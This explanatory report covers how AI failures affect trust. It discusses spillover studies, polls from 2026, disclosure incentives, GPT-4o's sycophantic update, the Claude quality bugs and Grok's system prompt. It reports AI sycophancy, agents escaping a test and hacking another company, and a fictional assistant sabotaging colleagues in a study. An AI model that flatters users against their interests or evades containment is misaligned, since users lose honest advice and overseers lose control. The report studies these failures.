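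Another group would use a faultless assistant with a false warning that it took commissions. If people in this group abandoned it as readily as others abandoned the assistant that really took commissions, the warning would protect some users but lead others to give up a good service for no reason.

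## One system's failure and trust in all AI

When an AI system fails, people may also lose trust in systems whose makers had nothing to do with the failure. In a study by Smith and colleagues, for example, participants thought less of AI assistants in general after dealing with one manipulative chatbot. Two other groups of researchers have studied this spillover directly, one using wrong decisions about government benefits and the other using deliberate sabotage in an office.

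### Errors in government services

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. In the first, 205 people read an article based on a real case in Arkansas, where the state had cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the hours, and the others read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of about the same size in a sample matched to the US population and among people who worked or had trained in technology, using different articles.

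The researchers think this happens because people see algorithms as more similar to one another than humans are. In another study, 502 people rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work were to one another, averaging 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. This perceived similarity statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. Participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI made no difference.

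A further study gives stronger evidence because it changed how similar participants believed the algorithms were. Some participants read that states hire different contractors, so their algorithms "share very few similarities". They rated the second algorithm's likelihood of error at 4.64, while those who had not read this rated it at 5.28. Only the higher rating was significantly above the rating for a person (4.45). Expectations also improved when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing the system as alien once a human is involved. A simpler explanation is that people expect the human to catch mistakes.

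Everyone in the studies read about a failure before rating the second algorithm, so some of the difference between algorithms and people may have existed beforehand. Longoni and colleagues reply that a general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared when people read that the systems differed. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much a single failure changed anyone's expectations.

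Most of the studies measured expected errors, and only one measured trust. Its participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person that a police department used to prevent child abuse. They then rated their trust in a different police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Expected errors explained only about a quarter of that gap. Many participants may simply not have wanted an algorithm to do this work. In three other studies, people were also less inclined to apply for benefits or submit a consumer complaint if an algorithm would handle it. They may then go without money they are entitled to because an algorithm made a mistake in another state.

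Longoni and colleagues call this overgeneralising, because government agencies get their systems from many different suppliers. Generalising can be reasonable with chatbots, because companies often build them on the same model. If two travel companies use one model for their booking assistants, a customer who gets a wrong date from the first should check the dates she gets from the second. Spillover makes trust less well calibrated only when the other system doesn't share the cause of the failure.

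### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether deliberate misconduct by one AI also affects attitudes towards other AIs. Participants read about an office assistant whose department had an important deadline. In one version, the assistant intentionally downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and many of them were scolded for poor performance. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure and nothing went wrong. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a human for others.

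Participants rated both the assistant and the group it belonged to on three measures, each from 1 to 7. "Negative moral agency" was how likely they thought it was to act immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders. "Positive moral agency" was how likely it was to act well, for instance by saving someone in danger. "Moral patiency" was how much it deserved moral concern, such as being treated with respect.

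The first study had 720 participants, who rated either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. The second had 684, who read about an assistant called Ezal and rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows negative moral agency for the assistant's group.

| Study | Group rated | After the ordinary download | After the sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
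| 1 | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| 2 | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| 2 | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, the sabotage harmed the reputation of both AIs and humans, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In the second, it harmed the reputation of AIs but had no detectable effect on people's view of humanity. The other two measures followed the same pattern. People who had read about the sabotage thought that AIs in general were less likely to act well and deserved less moral concern.

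Manoli and colleagues call the second result a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as all alike but know how much humans vary. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people already knew humans sometimes behave badly and so learned little from one more example. After the sabotage, people judged AIs in general more harshly than before, but they still rated AIs as less immoral than humans.

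The second study can't show why spillover to humans disappeared, because three things changed at once. The assistant had a name, the group being rated was much wider, and participants rated humans and AIs side by side. The wider group alone may explain the result, since one personal assistant's dishonesty is better evidence about other personal assistants than about humans in general.

These were also judgements of morality. Believing that chatbots are likely to break rules is close to rating their integrity low, and it would probably make people less willing to give one their credit card number. But Manoli and colleagues didn't ask about trust, and participants didn't have to decide whether to use another system. The story also made it clear that the assistant meant to do harm, which is rarely so obvious in a real incident.

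### Which kind of failure spreads further

Both reliability failures and values failures can therefore affect how people see other AI systems, but these studies can't show which kind has the larger effect. Longoni and colleagues compared an algorithm with a person after the same mistake and asked about future mistakes. Manoli and colleagues compared a bad act with an ordinary one and asked about morality. The half-point gap in the Arkansas study can't be compared directly with the rise of about one point after the chatbot's sabotage.

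How much one system's failure gives people reason to doubt others may depend more on what the systems have in common than on whether the failure is one of ability or values. If the traveller's assistant misreads a date, she has reason to doubt other assistants that use the same model. If it takes a commission, she has reason to doubt other travel companies that make money the same way, even if their software is completely different. When a model has picked up an unwanted priority in training, models that other developers trained in a similar way may have it too.

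The experiment proposed for the booking assistant could test this if participants could switch to a different company's assistant. The group that got the right flight would be the baseline that Longoni and colleagues' studies lack.

### Opinion polls after the summer of 2026

Polls might show whether spillover also happens outside experiments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed security incidents of its own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll also found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since the question was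 first asked in March.

That share had been 36% in August. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The August poll also came after the first disclosures in July, so it isn't a clean baseline.

Other polls have asked the same question over a longer period. The table gives the results for three of them.

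| Poll | View of AI | Before the incidents | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, voters only | Could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about its growing use | 37% (2021), 52% (June 2026) | No reading yet |

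*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents. It then hardly changed between March and September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that voters' fear of losing control of AI was also about the same as a year earlier, although the incidents seem directly relevant to it.

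Pew's figures come from a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) appeared in August, after the first disclosures, but its data predate them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), which Pew published on 29 October, also uses data from before the disclosures. Its finding that Americans want humans to review what AI does in healthcare fits Longoni and colleagues' result on human oversight, but it can't be a reaction to the incidents.

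In a later AP-NORC poll, from early October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Another later poll, covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computer systems. The hacking question is the closest to the incidents, but one poll can't show whether opinion changed, and some respondents may have been thinking of criminals who use AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

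### Why the polls can't isolate the incidents

Many other things were affecting opinion at the same time. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected job losses were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Someone who fears for her job may say that AI companies aren't doing enough to prevent harm even if she hasn't heard of any hacking.

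There was also an election on 3 November, and AI had become a campaign issue, partly because many people opposed data centres near their homes over electricity costs, water use and noise. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. Voters often adopt their party's position during a campaign, so some may have been repeating what their candidates said.

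The effect of the industry's warnings on opinion is even harder to separate from that of the incidents. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Those calls may have alarmed people who had paid no attention to the hacking. The incidents may also have affected opinion indirectly if they helped prompt the calls.

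For the same reasons, flat results don't prove that the incidents did no damage. Good news about AI in medicine or science may have offset it, or many people may already have distrusted the industry too much for another incident to matter. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that only 5% of respondents in the March Quinnipiac poll thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development. That is a low rating for benevolence, and it came months before the agents' hacking became public.

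Use of AI also grew while opinion of it worsened. The share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March, while the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21%. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, although most said it was bad for society. When pollsters ask about AI, people may think of data centres and chief executives rather than the chatbots they use themselves.

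A survey with random assignment would be more informative. Pollsters could have half the respondents read a short, accurate account of one company's incident, then ask everyone how much they trust that company, its main rivals and AI in general. Lower trust in the rivals among those who read the account would be spillover. Pollsters could also interview the same people before and after a new incident, though those who hear about it may differ from those who don't.

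### Who pays when a company discloses a failure

Because of spillover, a company's failure can also drive customers away from its competitors. Longoni and colleagues give the example of Best Buy, an American electronics chain that used another firm's algorithm to limit how much customers could return. The algorithm wrongly banned many customers from returning products. The resulting class-action lawsuit targeted Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refund policies.

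An example with invented numbers shows the effect on incentives. Suppose five developers of equal size have all had a similar failure, and one of them discloses it. The disclosure costs the industry $100 million in lost business. The discloser alone bears $40 million of this because of damage to its own reputation. The other $60 million comes from lower trust in AI generally and is split equally among the five. The discloser therefore loses $52 million and each of the other four loses $12 million, although their systems are no better.

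Silence might also look cheaper to the company whose system failed. Suppose a hidden failure has a one in five chance of coming out, and exposure would double the damage to the company's own reputation to $80 million. With its share of the general damage, the company would lose $92 million if exposed, so the expected cost of silence is about $18 million. On these numbers, disclosure makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is above about 57%. The calculation leaves out the users, who keep relying on a system without knowing about its fault.

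Spillover also weakens the incentive to prevent failures. A $70 million safeguard that was certain to prevent this failure would have saved the industry $100 million, with $52 million going to the company and $48 million to its rivals. The safeguard would therefore be worth buying for the industry as a whole, but not for the company alone.

A developer may lose less by reporting a failure itself than if a journalist reports it first, just as people rated the chatbot Drew as more trustworthy when it corrected its own mistake than when another source did. But all of Drew's users learned of the mistake, whereas a silent rival's customers may never learn of its failure. Spillover also reduces the discloser's disadvantage. If the whole $100 million loss came from lower trust in AI generally, each company would lose $20 million and the discloser would be no worse off than its competitors, who would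 then have more reason to want it to keep quiet.

A company can also influence how the damage is divided between itself and its rivals. In one of Longoni and colleagues' studies, people expected another algorithm to repeat an algorithm's mistake (5.14 out of 7) more than they expected another brand to repeat a brand's mistake (4.21). A developer that describes its failure as a problem with all AI models may therefore pass some of the damage on to its rivals. The rivals would prefer people to blame that developer's carelessness. Either description could be true, and each company has a reason to choose the one that damages it less.

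Rivals can also claim that their systems are different. In the study of state contractors, a message saying so removed the spillover, but it came from researchers with nothing to sell, so a competitor's advertisement might convince fewer people. If the advertisement did convince customers and the rival's model had the same fault, they would keep relying on a system they had good reason to check.

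A rule requiring every developer to report its failures would remove the advantage companies gain by staying silent, as long as someone could detect unreported failures. It wouldn't prevent a general loss of trust in AI, but that loss would be justified if the reports revealed the same fault in most systems.

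## GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

A duty to report failures covers only those the developer has noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that did well in the company's tests and pleased the users who tried it early. Within days, the company withdrew it for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

### The update and two explanations

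OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, its most widely used model at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users soon reported the model fawning on them, even in contexts that didn't call for agreement. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

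OpenAI wrote on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called this explanation "relatively thin". A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the company had sidestepped the "absurd, unearned praise" and added, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation."

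On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It admitted that some of its own testers had sensed a problem before the launch. Willison was much happier with this account and compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after an outage.

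### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

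An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the user ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody decided that it should.

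Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding and of the model's behaviour in chat. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old version. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the model. Both kinds of test gave good results. But the A/B test measured much the same approval that the new training signal rewarded, so it was poorly suited to catching harm from that signal. No launch test measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time.

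The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

Before the rollback, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Afterwards, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B test results were good and the evidence of a problem came from testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce even subtle updates along with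 their known limitations. Outsiders can see whether release notes list limitations, but not whether OpenAI has ever held back a model because testers disliked how it behaved.

### An error in training and a values failure in the model

There are good reasons to call the flattery a bug, as Willison did. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the model did not do what the company wanted. A mistake in combining training signals caused the flattery.

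But the model was able to do what those signals rewarded, and a more capable model trained in the same way might flatter more skilfully. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, which describes an aim, and OpenAI's word "disingenuous" is a criticism of integrity. This was a values failure, even where users enjoyed it, because the model put users' approval above their interests, against OpenAI's stated principles.

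The two descriptions are compatible because OpenAI's staff made an error in training, and that error gave the model a priority nobody had chosen. Users need to hear about both. Someone whose chatbot told her she was right to stop speaking to her sister needs to know that it might have said so to please her.

Flattery looks like goodwill, unlike the booking assistant's commission. When a chatbot tells a user that her business plan is brilliant, the praise feels like evidence that the chatbot is on her side.

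### Whether people trust a chatbot that flatters them

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy was. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average, so the April update was an extreme case of a common tendency.

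The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour.

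They nonetheless rated its answers almost half a point higher for quality and were 0.6 points more willing to use it again. Their trust in its competence and in its integrity each rose by more than 0.4 points. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the other two experiments, people read about someone else's quarrel and imagined it was theirs. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

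In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that took the other side, but not with a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told that they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. After 500 people had briefly tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

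More flattery does not always increase users' approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. The table shows people's satisfaction alongside the results of two automated tests. In one, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. In the other, the model received each side's account of the same quarrel in turn, and the researchers counted how often it told both parties that they were not to blame.

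| Version of the model | Answers still correct after pressure | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% | – |
| No special instructions | 60% | 25% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | +0.52 |

Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the other three, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions. Extra flattery had no detectable benefit over that ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version was already agreeable. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed small differences. It also can't show whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model worded it. If the problem was the wording, a developer could make an accurate model more popular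 without making it agree more.

The evidence on harm is mixed, too. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or, among another 198 people, in the quality of emails they revised with the model's feedback. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But in a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. The harm seems clearest when people ask about their own conduct and the alternative is an adviser who would have told them they were wrong.

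### How flattery misleads without false statements

Batista and Griffiths explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) how a chatbot can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Users trying to learn how the world works need examples drawn from the world, but a sycophantic chatbot draws them from what the users already believe. If users treat these examples as independent evidence, they become more confident with each one without getting closer to the truth.

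Suppose a user has to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. She believes the numbers go up in twos, but any rising series fits. A sycophantic AI offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both series fit the real rule, so the AI has told her nothing false, but she becomes more confident in the wrong rule. A random series that fits the real rule, such as 3, 7, 20, would have exposed her mistake. In the researchers' experiment, sycophantic feedback kept people from discovering the rule and inflated their confidence.

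Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025) found in an experiment on political attitudes that a one-sided choice of facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that a chatbot could present the other side and still be pleasant. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users asked whether a chatbot is biased may answer wrongly.

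### Telling users that a chatbot flatters

If users can't recognise flattery, a company could warn them about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict of their own with a flattering version of GPT-4o. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The shortest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the longest also said that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

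Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its competence by 0.11. They had no statistically significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. People who had read a warning felt just as understood by the chatbot as those who had not.

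The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they reduced trust in the chatbot's competence. The researchers had decided beforehand to rule out a useful benefit only if the data excluded a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. Among the explicit warnings, the data met that standard only for the longer one's effect on willingness to make amends. Still, even the largest benefit the results allow, about 0.2 standard deviations, would be small.

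General warnings may fail because people think flattery works only on others, according to one explanation the researchers suggest. In the DISARM study, flags did protect people from a manipulative chatbot, and these marked particular phrases in its replies as people read them. A blog post announcing a sycophancy problem gives users even less warning than a banner does.

### The protest in August 2025

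On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the social network X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said that people depended on it for work or other practical tasks.

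OpenAI considered the closeness that some users valued most in GPT-4o to be partly a safety problem. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Users were also divided. In the online discussions covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% raised serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy, 10% were positive about it or related behaviour, and only 1.3% said that it had damaged their trust.

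The protest doesn't show that people wanted the April update back. OpenAI had withdrawn that version more than three months earlier, so the protesters were defending a milder one. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-4o's manner. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, which can't represent the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT.

Some of these users experienced the correction itself as a trust violation. One told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that removing the model was a "really great way to lose our trust forever". In October, the company promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). It gave about two weeks' notice before finally retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Notice gives people time to adjust, but it doesn't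 settle whether the model's old manner was a fault. A developer that thinks it was has to explain the harm to users who experienced the model as kind.

### Failures that satisfied users don't report

In April 2025, users' complaints revealed GPT-4o's flattery better than OpenAI's tests did, but that was because the praise was absurd. Milder flattery attracts less attention. Naveed and Fain tested a model without special instructions, and it sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time, compared with half the time for a neutral model. People rated it highly.

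Users will complain if an AI books the wrong ticket, but they can't complain about flattery unless they know what an honest adviser would have said. When flattery convinces a user that they were right in a quarrel, the other person never gets an apology and may be worse off than the user, but can't rate the response. Incident databases that depend on complaints will miss many of these cases too.

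Satisfaction scores can even be higher for conversations that risk harming users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases in which it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or script their personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a rating given at the end of the chat would not capture that regret.

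A fall in satisfaction after an update is therefore a reasonable sign of a reliability failure, while a rise may mean that the model has become more useful or more flattering. To tell which, a developer has to test the model's behaviour directly. The test that presents both sides of a quarrel doesn't depend on users' opinions, because a model that tells each party that the other is to blame can't be right both times. If a developer published such results with each update, users could learn about the flattery without having to notice it themselves.

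## Claude's degraded answers and Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude complained that its answers had got worse, although the company's tests showed nothing wrong. Some accused Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose. A month earlier, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had praised Hitler. Both companies blamed engineering faults outside the model. Readers can judge such an explanation by asking whether the stated cause accounts for the behaviour, whether outsiders can check it, whether the fix addresses it, and whether the failure happened again.

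### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. By this account, the models had not changed, so these were operational failures.

| Bug | Models affected | Dates | Effect | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Worse answers | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
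| Output corruption | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September (28 August for Opus) | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | Not stated |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) | Likeliest next word sometimes missing | Not stated |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads traffic among servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong server.

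A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends so many. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server at random, someone who sent 50 would have about a one in three chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, the errors were clustered because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages usually went there too. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

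The compiler bug surfaced when engineers removed a workaround for an earlier problem. Claude writes by estimating the probability of each possible next word and choosing among the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely word was sometimes missing from the list because parts of the calculation used different levels of precision. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. After it was removed, Claude could answer the same question well one time and badly the next.

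Anthropic normally checks changes with standard tests and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An average score can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose Claude gets 80% of test questions right on the correct server and only 40% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, its overall score falls by 0.3 percentage points, a drop too small for an ordinary test to distinguish from chance.

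The complaints were also hard to interpret because each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

### Suspicions about money

Every answer uses computing power that an AI company must pay for, while many subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee. A company could therefore save money by quietly giving subscribers a weaker model, and they would have no way to tell. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied any significant change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. By 9 September 2025, Anthropic was using its status page to respond to similar accusations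 from its own users, as Willison noted.

In that early notice, Anthropic said the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. In the postmortem, it gave the figures and wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It supported this denial with several pages of technical detail, including some code, and admitted that it had not met its own standard. The experiments on apologies and denials would also favor admitting incompetence while denying a bad motive, so Anthropic's choice of this reply is little evidence of whether the denial was true.

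The technical detail makes the denial more believable, since putting Thai words into English answers would not save money. But it was reasonable for users to suspect a link with cost or demand. The output corruption and the compiler bug both involved code meant to make Claude run faster, and a change in traffic management made the routing error much worse. Anthropic's efforts to improve efficiency had accidentally harmed quality. The company later replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

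Willison was "really glad" that Anthropic had published so much detail, but he thought its reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that other developers discussed how hard it must be to run one service on three kinds of hardware. A subscriber who paid $200 a month complained on an online forum that Anthropic had offered no credits. These reactions come only from posts and press reports, which can't show how most users felt or how many believed the denial.

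### The complaints about Claude Code in 2026

The suspicion returned the following spring. On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Users speculated that Anthropic was trying to save money, according to Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, and one wrote, "I can't trust anything it does anymore". Others called the perceived decline "AI shrinkflation", meaning they were paying the same price for a weaker product. A VentureBeat article quoted in Instapundit's *HMM* called the claims of deliberate degradation unproven and reported that Anthropic employees had denied them.

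On 23 April, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed the reported problems to three changes to the software around the model. In one of them, on 4 March, Anthropic had deliberately lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits, and users' allowances lasted longer. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and let people switch back, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, it reversed the decision on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

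The other two changes unintentionally made Claude's answers worse. A change on 26 March was meant to make Claude Code discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made it do this at every later step, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction after one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

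Anthropic also wrote in the April postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This is defensible, since the models stayed the same and anyone could choose high effort. But Anthropic had deliberately reduced the amount of thinking for people who kept the default setting. Those who suspected a deliberate change were partly right, even if they were wrong about the motive. Less thinking also uses less computing power, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

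Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". This time Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, modest compensation that the 2025 report had not offered. Later notices with similar wording can describe a different kind of failure. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from 27 November, was about requests that returned errors, not worse answers.

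### Grok's unauthorised instruction in May

xAI's explanations in 2025 mostly concerned Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any user writes to it. In February, X users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

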